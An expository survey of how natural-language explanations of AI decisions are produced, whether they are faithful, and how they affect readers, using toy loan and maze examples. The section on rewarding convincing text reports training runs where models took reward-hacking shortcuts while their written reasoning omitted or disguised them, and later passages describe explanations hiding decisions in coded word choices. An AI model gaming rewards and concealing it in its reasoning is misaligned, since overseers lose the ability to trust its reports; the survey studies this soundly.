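# Explanations in Words of What an AI Model Relies On: How They Are Made, Whether They Are Faithful, and What They Do to Users' Judgement

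## What an explanation in words can be made from

An explanation in words of an AI model's decision is a short text, usually a sentence or a paragraph, that software writes to give a reason for what the model did, such as turning down a loan, pricing a house or making a move in a game. Producing this text was fairly easy for the earliest systems. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, applied rules that people had written, so it could answer the question "why?" by displaying the rule it had just used. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast such programs with today's models, which contain no such rule to display. Software that explains a modern model has to build its text from other material, and that material limits what the text can truthfully contain.

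### Models, agents and their insides

An AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples, or letting it act and scoring the results, and adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve the scores. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't design what the model ends up computing, and they mostly can't work that out by inspecting the numbers afterwards.

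Some models give a single answer, such as an estimate of a house's price, while an agent chooses a sequence of actions. In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training agents by trial and error, the agent observes a state (in a video game, the picture on the screen), takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines the standard terms. The agent's policy, written π, determines which action it takes in each state. Many agents also compute a value function, V(s), which estimates how much reward the agent will receive from state s onward if it follows its policy. An action-value function, Q(s, a), estimates the same thing if the agent first takes action a.

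Suppose an agent in a maze game like Pac-Man reaches a junction. A ghost is coming down the right-hand corridor, a row of food pellets runs off to the left, and the agent turns left. Why did its policy score "left" above the other moves?

The network turns the picture on the screen into a score for "left" through a series of layers, stages of arithmetic that each work on the output of earlier ones. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while processing one piece of input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity, and the two are alike at least in that nobody can understand them just by looking.

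A cruder way to study the left turn leaves the layers alone and asks which parts of the input mattered. An attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to an output. When the input is an image, researchers usually show the scores as a heat map over its regions, which they call a saliency map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring a small patch of the game screen, running the network again and measuring how far its scores for the possible moves had shifted:

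$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here I is the current screen (the earlier frames are left unchanged), I′ is the same screen with a blur centred on the pixel (i, j), and π_u is the list of the network's raw scores for the available moves. Calculating S across the whole screen produces a map that is bright where S is large, so the ghost appears bright if blurring it changes the scores a lot.

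The other component writes the sentences. Older systems filled in templates, but now this component is nearly always a large language model, a network trained to continue text. It can write fluently about why an agent turned left whether or not it has any evidence about the cause. A specific false claim stated as fact is called a confabulation, or a "hallucination" in much of the technical literature. Readers are poor at catching confabulations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that lay participants struggled to pick out the invented facts in explanations of an agent's behaviour.

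### Four kinds of access

At a minimum, the writer of an explanation has a record of the model's inputs and outputs. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a system that explains moves in the arcade game Frogger from this kind of record. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and trained a translation network to turn a game state and a move into the sort of remark a player would make. The result is a rationalisation, an explanation written as if a person had made the decision, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that it need not match how the agent chose. Zhang and colleagues draw more directly on the agent's behaviour. They fit a simple decision tree to it and give a language model the branch that applies to the current state. A writer with only inputs and outputs might say of the maze agent, "It turned left to get away from the ghost on the right."

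Such a text can report regularities, such as that the agent usually turns away when a ghost is near, but it can't settle which of several possible policies produced the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an engineer moving east in a search-and-rescue game. The move fits both a policy of clearing rubble as soon as possible and a policy of visiting every unexplored room first. Watching for longer would distinguish these two, because eventually one engineer would clear rubble that the other would walk past.

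Watching an agent play for longer doesn't always reveal what it relies on. Greydanus and colleagues trained game agents on screens with a few "hint pixels" along the top, which encoded the move an expert player would most likely make. Control agents were given random values there instead, so they had to learn from the game itself. By the end of training, both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their play. Saliency maps showed the difference clearly in all three games tested.

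An explanation in words can be made from attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input mattered to the model's output. Given a heat map of the junction, a writer might say, "The ghost in the right-hand corridor mattered most in the turn to the left." MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* describes a system in which a language model receives scores from SHAP, an attribution method, and only rewords them. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has language models choose among several explanation tools for agents and explain an action through key state variables, expected outcomes or what would have happened otherwise.

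This can show that the obvious explanation of an agent's behaviour is wrong. In Ms. Pac-Man, some of the partly trained agents that Greydanus and colleagues examined were not tracking the ghosts. They seemed to track their own position by the look of the corridors, which changes as the dots disappear. It would have been wrong to describe one of those agents as running from a ghost, even if it looked that way on screen.

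But the scores don't show how the ghost affected the network's output. S in the formula is a square, so it is positive whether the ghost made the agent move away or come closer, as it might after a power pellet, when the agent can eat ghosts. SHAP scores do have a plus or minus sign, but they too show only how much a feature moved the output, not how it did so. There is also some doubt about the scores themselves. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different accounts of the same prediction, and that some have proved insensitive to the parameters of the model they are meant to describe. Milani and colleagues complain that most claims in the saliency papers they surveyed were either stories made up after looking at the map or stories made up beforehand and then compared with it. A language model that turns a heat map into prose could easily make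 up a story too.

An explanation can also be made from the model's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes, which are very small classifiers (160 parameters in this case), to predict from the activation for one square of the board whether the agent would later step onto that square and, if so, from which side. When drawn as arrows over the whole board, the predictions mostly joined up into routes, so a left turn could be predicted some way ahead. The researchers then altered the activations and steered the agent into a different plan, which is good evidence that the routes influenced what the agent did.

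A probe picks from a fixed list of labels. To get sentences, researchers have trained language models to accept activations as input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer free-form questions about activations, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild it from the description. Given the maze agent's activation at the junction, such a model might write: "Ghost closing in from the right; going left keeps clear of it."

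An explanation made from the agent's activations could report things that haven't appeared on the screen or in its behaviour, such as a route it has yet to take. But reading the activations can't by itself establish that the agent uses the information in them. To test how often the agent used each kind of information, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a probe for it, edited the activations until the probe's output changed, and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match.

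| What the probe reads | Accuracy of the reading (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the behaviour to match, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The middle row is a problem for anyone explaining why the agent turned left. The agent's upcoming direction was fairly easy to read from its activations, but changing it there mostly had no effect. This may be partly because Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square in question, and they suspect that the neighbouring squares still held the old plan. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the agent acted on information just because its activations contain it.

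The remaining option is to ask the model. A small game network cannot reply, so this example uses a language model that plays from a text description of the maze. It might answer, "I turned left because the ghost on my right was getting close." In principle, this answer could draw on anything in the model, because the same model chose the move. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its decision and has no information about that process to consult. They call such explanations highly plausible, meaning that people find them convincing, but questionably faithful. A faithful explanation accurately describes what the decision depended on.

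The evidence is more mixed than that argument suggests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those other models are stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found a similar advantage after training models for the task, but also found that the ability is often missing before such training. Barez and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, no better than they guessed other models'. They conclude that this sort of privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not something to count on. Nobody can tell from the answer about the ghost alone whether it came from access to the decision or from general knowledge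 of maze games, in which moving away from ghosts is nearly always the right thing to say.

### Four sentences about one turn

The four sentences about the ghost would be hard to trace to their sources without their labels. They all name the ghost, they are short and sensible, and a reader would probably accept any of them.

But suppose the agent turns left at this junction every time, whether or not a ghost is there, because a fixed opening scored well in training. Greydanus and colleagues reported a similar case in Pong. They first thought the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen before shooting high. But just before the shot, the saliency map covered little besides the agent's own paddle, and they concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent.

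If the maze agent plays by a fixed habit like that, the ghost has no effect on its move and all four sentences mislead, but some would be much easier to catch than others. Someone with only the record of play would need to see enough visits to the junction without a ghost. Blurring the ghost would leave the scores for the moves unchanged, so a language model working from the heat map would have to invent a role for the ghost to mention it. The activation might well contain the ghost's position, which could be read correctly even though the agent never uses it. A language model that played by the same habit could still give its answer about the ghost.

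Any such text raises three questions: how software made it, whether it is true of the model, and whether it helps a reader judge the model. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. Readers can misjudge a model even when an explanation is revealing, as a small survey by Greydanus and colleagues shows, using pictures instead of words. They showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which relied on the hint pixels, and asked which had the more robust strategy. After the plain videos, 15 chose the agent that relied on the hints and 11 chose the control. With saliency maps added, the numbers were 8 and 18. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look, since everyone saw the plain videos first. Even with the hint pixels highlighted, 13 of the 31 still chose wrongly or couldn't tell.

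## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

A sentence about the ghost could convince a reader whether or not the ghost affected the agent's turn. Researchers usually call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately describes the model's true reasoning process. They usually take these terms from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about models that process language. Both words were already in use. Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful" in this sense to a 1985 paper, and they list authors who wrote about roughly the same property under names such as fidelity, accountability and descriptive accuracy. They complained that many authors conflated plausibility and faithfulness, and that most never stated which one they were measuring.

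### A loan model with three inputs

The difference is easiest to see in a model small enough to write out. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants like this:

$$\text{risk} = 0.1\,(\text{low income}) + 0.7\,(\text{postcode}) + 0.2\,(\text{late payment})$$

Each input is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and "postcode" applies to anyone who lives in an area on the bank's list. The model refuses the loan if the risk is 0.5 or above. If all three inputs apply to an applicant, the risk is 1.0, so the model refuses.

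The bank's software might then write, "We refused this loan because of a low income and a late payment." This explanation is plausible because both facts are true of the applicant and banks do refuse loans for such reasons. But with both inputs set to 0, the risk is still 0.7, which is a refusal. The faithful explanation is "postcode", because without it the risk falls to 0.3 and the model approves the loan. The postcode decides the outcome for all eight possible applicants, since the four with a listed postcode score at least 0.7 and the other four score at most 0.3.

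An explanation can have either property without the other:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "Postcode", to a loan officer who knows that lenders use them | "Low income and a late payment" |
| **Implausible** | "Postcode", to an applicant who expects to hear about money | "The application arrived on a Tuesday" |

Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader, which is why "postcode" appears twice. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a patient may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would spot its flaw.

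Researchers worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and assumes the model used that reason. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts epilepsy. Its explanation cites blood counts and hormone levels, which reassures the doctor, but the prediction really depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit.

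### Why approval can't measure faithfulness

Suppose the bank wanted better prose and trained a text generator on explanations written by its loan officers. Loan officers write about income and missed payments, so the generator would learn to do the same. Nothing in its training depends on the weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The bank could swap the weights for income and postcode, and the generator would still write the same sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg single out generators trained on explanations written by people as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. The Frogger system of Ehsan and colleagues, which learned from players' remarks, is one of them.

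Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether the text is faithful doesn't help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell wouldn't need the explanation. (The loan model is an exception only because its whole formula fits on one line.) For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare the text with. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to scoring explanations against the right answers to the task, since people also need explanations of a model's mistakes, and the right answers reflect what people think the model should have done.

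Measuring whether explanations help people with their work doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that labels texts and displays a heat map over the words. When the label is right, the map highlights random content words, and when the label is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the first sort of map more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The maps are useful, but all of them misrepresent what the model relied on. This could also happen by accident, because users benefit whenever more convincing explanations tend to accompany right answers.

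The objection is only to having people judge the quality of an explanation, so they can still help with evaluation in other ways. In one test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see the input and the explanation and predict what the model will do. Researchers can then check the predictions against what the model does.

### What the existing tests assume

Most tests of faithfulness are experiments on the model, and each relies on assumptions about how models work. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use.

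The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. But a second bank's model could have only one rule, to refuse anyone with a listed postcode, and still agree with the first bank's model on all eight applicants. A careful method would accurately describe the first model as a weighted sum and the second as a single rule, yet the assumption would imply that the method is unfaithful. Fidelity rests on the same assumption. It measures how often an explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a decision tree, agrees with the model. The second bank's rule has perfect fidelity to the first bank's model on these applicants, though it leaves out two of the three inputs.

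Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Take the applicant with all three inputs and a neighbour who differs only in having a good income. The model refuses both because of their postcode. A generator that writes "low income" for the first and "late payment" for the second would fail a test based on this assumption, because it gives different reasons for the same decision. A generator that wrote "financial risk" for every refusal would pass easily. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are better at catching an unfaithful method than at certifying a faithful one, which would take a huge number of inputs.

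The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Erasure tests rely on it. They delete the parts of the input that an explanation names, or delete everything else, and run the model again. The two resulting measures are comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes when the named parts go, and sufficiency, which is how well the output holds up when only the named parts remain. For the applicant with all three inputs, the results are clear:

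| Explanation | Risk without the named inputs | Risk with only the named inputs |
|---|---|---|
| "Low income and a late payment" | 0.7 (refuse) | 0.3 (approve) |
| "Postcode" | 0.3 (approve) | 0.7 (refuse) |

Now suppose the bank becomes stricter and refuses at 0.3 or above. The postcode is still enough for a refusal, but so are the low income and the late payment together. Deleting either the postcode or the other two inputs therefore leaves the decision unchanged. A test that checks only whether the decision changes would reject both explanations, although each names something that was enough by itself.

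Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three assumptions holds for large language models. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may still call a review positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling, because it can use general knowledge instead. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that tests based on altering the input don't suit the explanations that language models give of their own decisions.

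That conclusion seems too strong. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation, as when researchers remove a word that the explanation names as important and the answer stays the same. Researchers can also repeat each run and measure how often irrelevant edits change the answer. The complications only make any single pass or fail weak evidence. Still, the question is unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that can vary from one task or model to another.

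### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers who look hard enough will find cases where any given explanation method is unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information and will differ from that process on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough when a model judges film reviews but not when it answers questions, or for some of a model's inputs but not others.

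The stricter bank, which refuses at 0.3, shows how the second kind of grading could work. It refuses five of the eight possible applicants. "Postcode" is the right explanation for three of them, who would get their loans without it. It is incomplete for the applicant with all three inputs, whose low income and late payment would be enough for a refusal. It is false for the fifth, who has a low income and a late payment but lives somewhere else. Someone who knew this could rely on "postcode" for the first three and look further into the other two.

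Jacovi and Goldberg wanted a standard for when a method is faithful enough to be useful, but left its exact form as an open problem. The standard presumably depends on the use. An explanation that is right for three refusals in five might help an engineer looking for faults, but it would not be good enough to send to rejected applicants.

### How rewarding convincing text could lower faithfulness

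So far, plausible text has only been unreliable. Some researchers suspect that training a model to write it makes matters worse. Agarwal and colleagues point out that language models learn from text written by people, so what they write sounds human by default. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this could work against faithfulness. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

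1. Training on ratings makes a model write more of whatever raters score highly.
2. Raters see the explanation but not the process behind the decision, so they score how convincing the explanation is.
3. For some decisions, an unfaithful explanation is more convincing than the faithful one.
4. The model can change what it writes about a decision without changing how it makes the decision.

It follows that, for those decisions, training will tend to replace faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

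The third premise is true of the loan refusal, at least for applicants. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a nastier example, in which a hypothetical system labels a film review as negative and highlights a word to justify the label. The review calls the film an interesting one about the history of Iran and adds that the writer was only disappointed by how short it was. The system has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and would have labelled this one positive if the film had been about Hawaii. But its highlights imitate those that people make, and people avoid giving a reason like that. So it highlights "disappointed", which makes its prejudice look like an innocent mistake.

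The fourth premise is less certain. Training could instead change the decision to fit the convincing text. If the bank's model came to rely on income and late payments instead of postcode, the explanation "low income and a late payment" would become faithful. But if the postcode helps the model predict who will repay, and training also rewards accurate predictions, changing the text loses less reward than changing the decision.

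*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, also reached the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model's use of words related to reward hacks fell by 61%, but the share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

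Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report on the model. Signs of shortcut-taking in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over the run. If that is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less often.

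This is good evidence for the fourth premise, since the model wrote less about its shortcuts without taking fewer of them. It is weaker evidence for the whole argument, because the run was small and separate from any production model, and the pressure came from a penalty on mentioning shortcuts rather than from human raters choosing the more convincing text. The model also still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

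Other kinds of pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward the further its output drifts from what the original model would have written. With this penalty, the model learned to take shortcuts while its written reasoning was about actually solving the problem, even though nobody had set out to reward persuasion.

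### Do the two properties conflict?

A plausible explanation can also be faithful. The argument applies only when the plausible explanation differs from the faithful one, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

*CAuSE* (2025) reports a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility in explanations of models that take both images and text. It measures faithfulness by how often the explainer's predictions match the model's, and plausibility by how closely the explainer's text resembles a reference explanation. Another explainer in the comparison scored higher than CAuSE on plausibility. But a reference explanation gives a sensible reason for an answer, and the model may have reached that answer for a different reason. The two scores are therefore likely to diverge whenever a model reaches its answers for odd reasons, and the trade-off may depend heavily on the models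 chosen.

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, got a more encouraging result. They tested six attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to classify short texts. Each method ranked the words of a text by their influence on the model's label. Lu and Ma measured faithfulness with erasure tests, and plausibility by comparing the rankings with those of GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert. Two methods that work by altering the input, LIME and Shapley values (the basis of SHAP), generally did best on faithfulness. On two of the three datasets, their four top-ranked words also overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60%.

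GPT-4 had seen only the text and the label, so it was guessing from general knowledge which words mattered. Its own rankings still did better than four of the six other methods in the tests of BERT on news posts. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.58, against 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.69 for LIME and no more than 0.44 for the other four. This is probably because these classifiers rely largely on the words a person would rely on, such as "enjoy" in a positive film review. Common sense is a fair guide to what such a classifier used, but it would be a very poor guide to what the loan model used.

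The study has several limitations. GPT-4's rankings agreed fairly well with those of one human researcher (correlations of 0.71 to 0.86), but this was a small check. Over the full list of words, the methods' rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. Erasure tests may also favour Shapley values and LIME, which get their scores by altering the input in much the same way. The explanations were ranked words, which leave less room for invention than sentences do.

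Developers can also change what they reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewarded models for mentioning the factors that had influenced their decisions and for leaving out those that hadn't. The correlation between what influenced a decision and what the explanation mentioned reached 0.66, where 0 would mean no relationship. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations built to fit the models' own predictions, and found that their explanations became more faithful in most settings. Training on the correct answers to the tasks didn't account for the gain. So the second premise describes how developers often train models, not how they have to. But these scores are proxies for faithfulness, and a model might learn to raise its score without explaining itself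 more faithfully.

### Faithful explanations that people misread

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness vague and incomplete. Their main example is a text classifier in which one part selects words from the text and a second part assigns a label based only on those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part provably received nothing else.

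But the first part could make the decision by itself and pass it on in code, for instance by selecting words near the beginning of the text for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The second part would still receive only the selected words, but those words would explain nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To find out whether it was possible in practice, they trained another network to predict such systems' decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. For one system, its predictions were right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41% of the time on news articles, where chance was 25%. On a set of medical texts they were no better than chance. So the positions often carried information about the decision, but the experiment doesn't show whether the second part used it.

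A similar worry applies to natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes another model's activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two could come to use words as a private code, and the second could then rebuild the activation perfectly from a text no person could understand.

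Readers also make mistakes. When people explain behaviour, they look for intentions as well as causes, which Jacovi and Goldberg call social attribution. They cite a 1944 experiment in which viewers saw emotions and motives in moving shapes. The applicant who reads "postcode" may decide that the bank thinks badly of her neighbours, but the weight of 0.7 doesn't express an opinion about anyone. She may also conclude that her income was fine, when it added 0.1 to her risk.

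Jacovi and Goldberg argue that making explanations more plausible wouldn't fix this, because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They recommend designing the system to match what readers will assume. In their version, the model first decides using the whole text. It then selects some words, and a final step checks that those words alone lead to the same decision. This check guarantees that a reader who takes the words as evidence for the decision is correct.

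### Usefulness as a third criterion

A faithful explanation that readers understand may still be of little use to them. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore add a third criterion, actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They present it as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute, because acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe. If the loan applicant believes "low income and a late payment", for example, she may spend a year finding a better job and clearing her record, then apply again, score 0.7 and get another refusal. The faithful explanation, "postcode", would spare her that year, but she could only complain or move house, while a regulator could do much more with it.

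Sometimes an unfaithful explanation is the useful one. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, 120. A faithful explanation would then be that it remembered, which teaches the student nothing, while "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120" is what the student needs. This is consistent with the suggestion by Herrewijnen and colleagues to treat a model's explanations as arguments that people can assess for themselves, because the student can check the multiplication without knowing anything about the model. The applicant can't do the same with "low income and a late payment", because she needs to know how the bank's model will treat her next application.

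## Stories about an agent's actions: rationalisation and reports of its state

The Frogger system that Ehsan and colleagues built in 2017 gives reasons for an agent's moves without claiming to report how the agent chose them. They defend this by arguing that people often have no conscious access to why they act and make up plausible reasons when pressed, yet listeners still accept those reasons as some insight into the person's mind. The researchers wanted software to give similar explanations quickly and in ordinary language, and they suggest adding another method if an operator needs a more accurate account.

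Other researchers have tried to make the sentences depend on the agent. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) contrast rationalisations, which justify a system's behaviour after the fact, with introspective explanations, which draw on its internal state. They argue that a rationalisation might help passengers to accept a self-driving car, but would help them less to understand what causes its behaviour. The contrast is useful, but a system can combine the two, taking some of its material from inside the agent and the rest from what people usually say, and its sentences don't show which parts came from which source.

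### Reasons borrowed from players

For the 2017 system, 12 people played Frogger while thinking aloud, which produced 225 moves, each with a spoken reason. Ehsan and colleagues turned these remarks into a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar sentences, so that they had correct answers to check the software against. The rules determine the sentence from the state of the game before a move, the move itself and the state after it. They then trained a translation network to reproduce the grammar's sentences. On moves outside its training data, the network's sentence matched the right rule between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have been right about 17% to 20% of the time.

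That accuracy does not depend on how an agent chooses, since the network would generate the same reason for any agent that made the move. The network also receives the state after the move, so its reason could draw on the outcome, which the agent may not have been able to predict.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with players' own words. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it aloud, and speech recognition transcribed the explanation. Players could correct the transcript immediately, and again after the game while watching a replay. In total, sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves.

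The translation model has two parts. An encoder takes in the board as a string of symbols, along with the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. A decoder then produces the reason word by word, weighting parts of the input differently for each word. Training adjusts both parts until the output resembles what players said in similar situations.

The researchers trained two versions of this model. The "focused-view" version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and the "complete-view" version received the whole board. The two versions generated different explanations for the same move to the right, and either would be a good reason for a person to make it. The focused-view explanation was about avoiding cars to the left and in front. The complete-view explanation was that the frog would be more centred and have more time to react to a car from either side.

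When 65 people compared the two styles, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the complete-view reasons and 15 in the agent with the focused-view ones. More people also preferred the complete-view style for explaining mistakes (46 to 17) and unexpected behaviour (45 to 18). Participants liked the foresight in it, and one thought that knowing the agent's plans would let people catch mistakes before they happened.

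But the agent might not have any plans. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a simple reinforcement learning agent could play the game well while seeing only a limited area around the frog. A reason about a log on the far side of the board would have described something such an agent couldn't see. The moves in the study came from human players, though, and the software wrote reasons for them afterwards, so the ratings could not have depended on whether a reason matched an agent's decision.

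In a 2017 experiment, fifty-three people watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave reasons for its moves, one only announced them, and one displayed utility values, which are numerical estimates of how good a move is. The robot that gave reasons was the most common favourite, and one participant said it felt like a friend. The robot that displayed utility values came last, though its output was the closest of the three to what a reinforcement learning agent computes.

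### Tying the text to a car's visual attention

Kim and colleagues worked with a controller, a neural network that turns dashcam video into an acceleration and a change of course. The network divides each image into a grid of 240 regions and describes each region i by a list of numbers, xᵢ. It then gives each region an attention weight, αᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and they determine how much of each region's description reaches the next stage:

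$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

A region with a weight close to zero contributes almost nothing to y, so the weights limit which parts of the image the decision can depend on.

A second network writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is slowing down because the light is red. It receives the controller's outputs and its own attention-weighted view of the video. Kim and colleagues built three versions, which differ mainly in how the second network gets its attention weights. The two aligned versions also used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. Three judges rated the reasons for 250 stretches of video, and the researchers counted a reason as correct if at least two judges did.

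| Version | Attention weights of the network that writes the text | Reasons rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment | The controller's own weights | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | Separate weights, with a training penalty for differing from the controller's | 66.0% |
| Rationalisation | Separate weights, with no penalty | 64.0% |

Weak alignment beat rationalisation by only five clips out of 250, which could easily be chance, and the version with the tightest link to the controller did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller gives weight to places where something important, such as a stop sign, might be, and that this confuses the network that writes the text. If so, the low score is only weak evidence against the link. An empty spot may well matter to a careful driver, but few people would mention it when explaining why a car slowed down.

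The training sentences came from people who watched nearly 7,000 videos of human drivers, imagined being a driving instructor, and wrote down what each driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these are rationalisations by observers, and that nobody could obtain true explanations of the controller to train on. So the second network learns to write what an observer would say, and alignment only steers it towards the parts of the scene that the controller gave weight to.

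Aligning the two networks' attention still rules out some mistakes. In one clip the controller's attention covered the vehicle in front, and the aligned versions produced the explanation that the car ahead was moving slowly. The rationalisation version missed that vehicle and produced the explanation that the car was turning right. But alignment concerns only where the two networks look. If a red light and another car's brake lights fall in the same region, the text might mention the red light when the controller responded to the brake lights. A region with a high weight may also not have affected the decision. Kim and colleagues point to an earlier method that filters out such regions by testing for a causal effect, but they left applying it to future work.

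### Facts with high attention in a text adventure

In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) built an agent whose internal material is partly readable to begin with. The agent, HEX-RL, plays text adventures such as Zork, in which the game describes a scene and the player types commands. It explains each command in four steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about the game's text, such as "What am I carrying?" The answers become facts, such as ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩, which go into a knowledge graph, a network of objects and the relations between them.
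2. The software divides the graph into four parts: the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as location.
3. The agent's network assigns attention weights to the entries in each part, and the weighted result goes into the choice of a command.
4. The software takes the entries with the highest weights and puts their facts into sentence templates.

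For example, when the agent takes an egg from a bird's nest, the explanation is that the egg is interactable. The templates prevent a language model from inventing a motive, but a fact will be wrong if the first step misreads the game.

The link between the facts and the command is looser than it looks. In simplified form, the network chooses its command from

$$v = q + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$$

where the gᵢ are the four parts of the graph, the αᵢ are the attention weights, and q is a separate summary of the whole graph and the game's text. This summary reaches the policy whatever the weights αᵢ are. A fact with a low weight could therefore still decide the command by way of q, and the explanation would leave it out.

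"The egg is interactable" also does little to explain why the agent takes the egg. To find a reason, Peng and colleagues record hundreds of games played by the trained agent and look for steps that depend on earlier ones. Whenever the agent opened the egg, it had already taken the egg, so opening it becomes a candidate reason for taking it. A language model trained on transcripts of human players then filters the candidates, keeping the later steps that a person would be likely to take. A final filter selects steps that share an object or a place, or that matter for the score.

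The first filter identifies what the game requires, which may not be what the agent was trying to achieve. An agent that picks up everything it can carry would also take the egg before opening it, and would get the same explanation. The second filter draws on human players again, so these longer explanations are partly rationalisations. Adding it increased raters' confidence in the agent and how well they felt they understood it.

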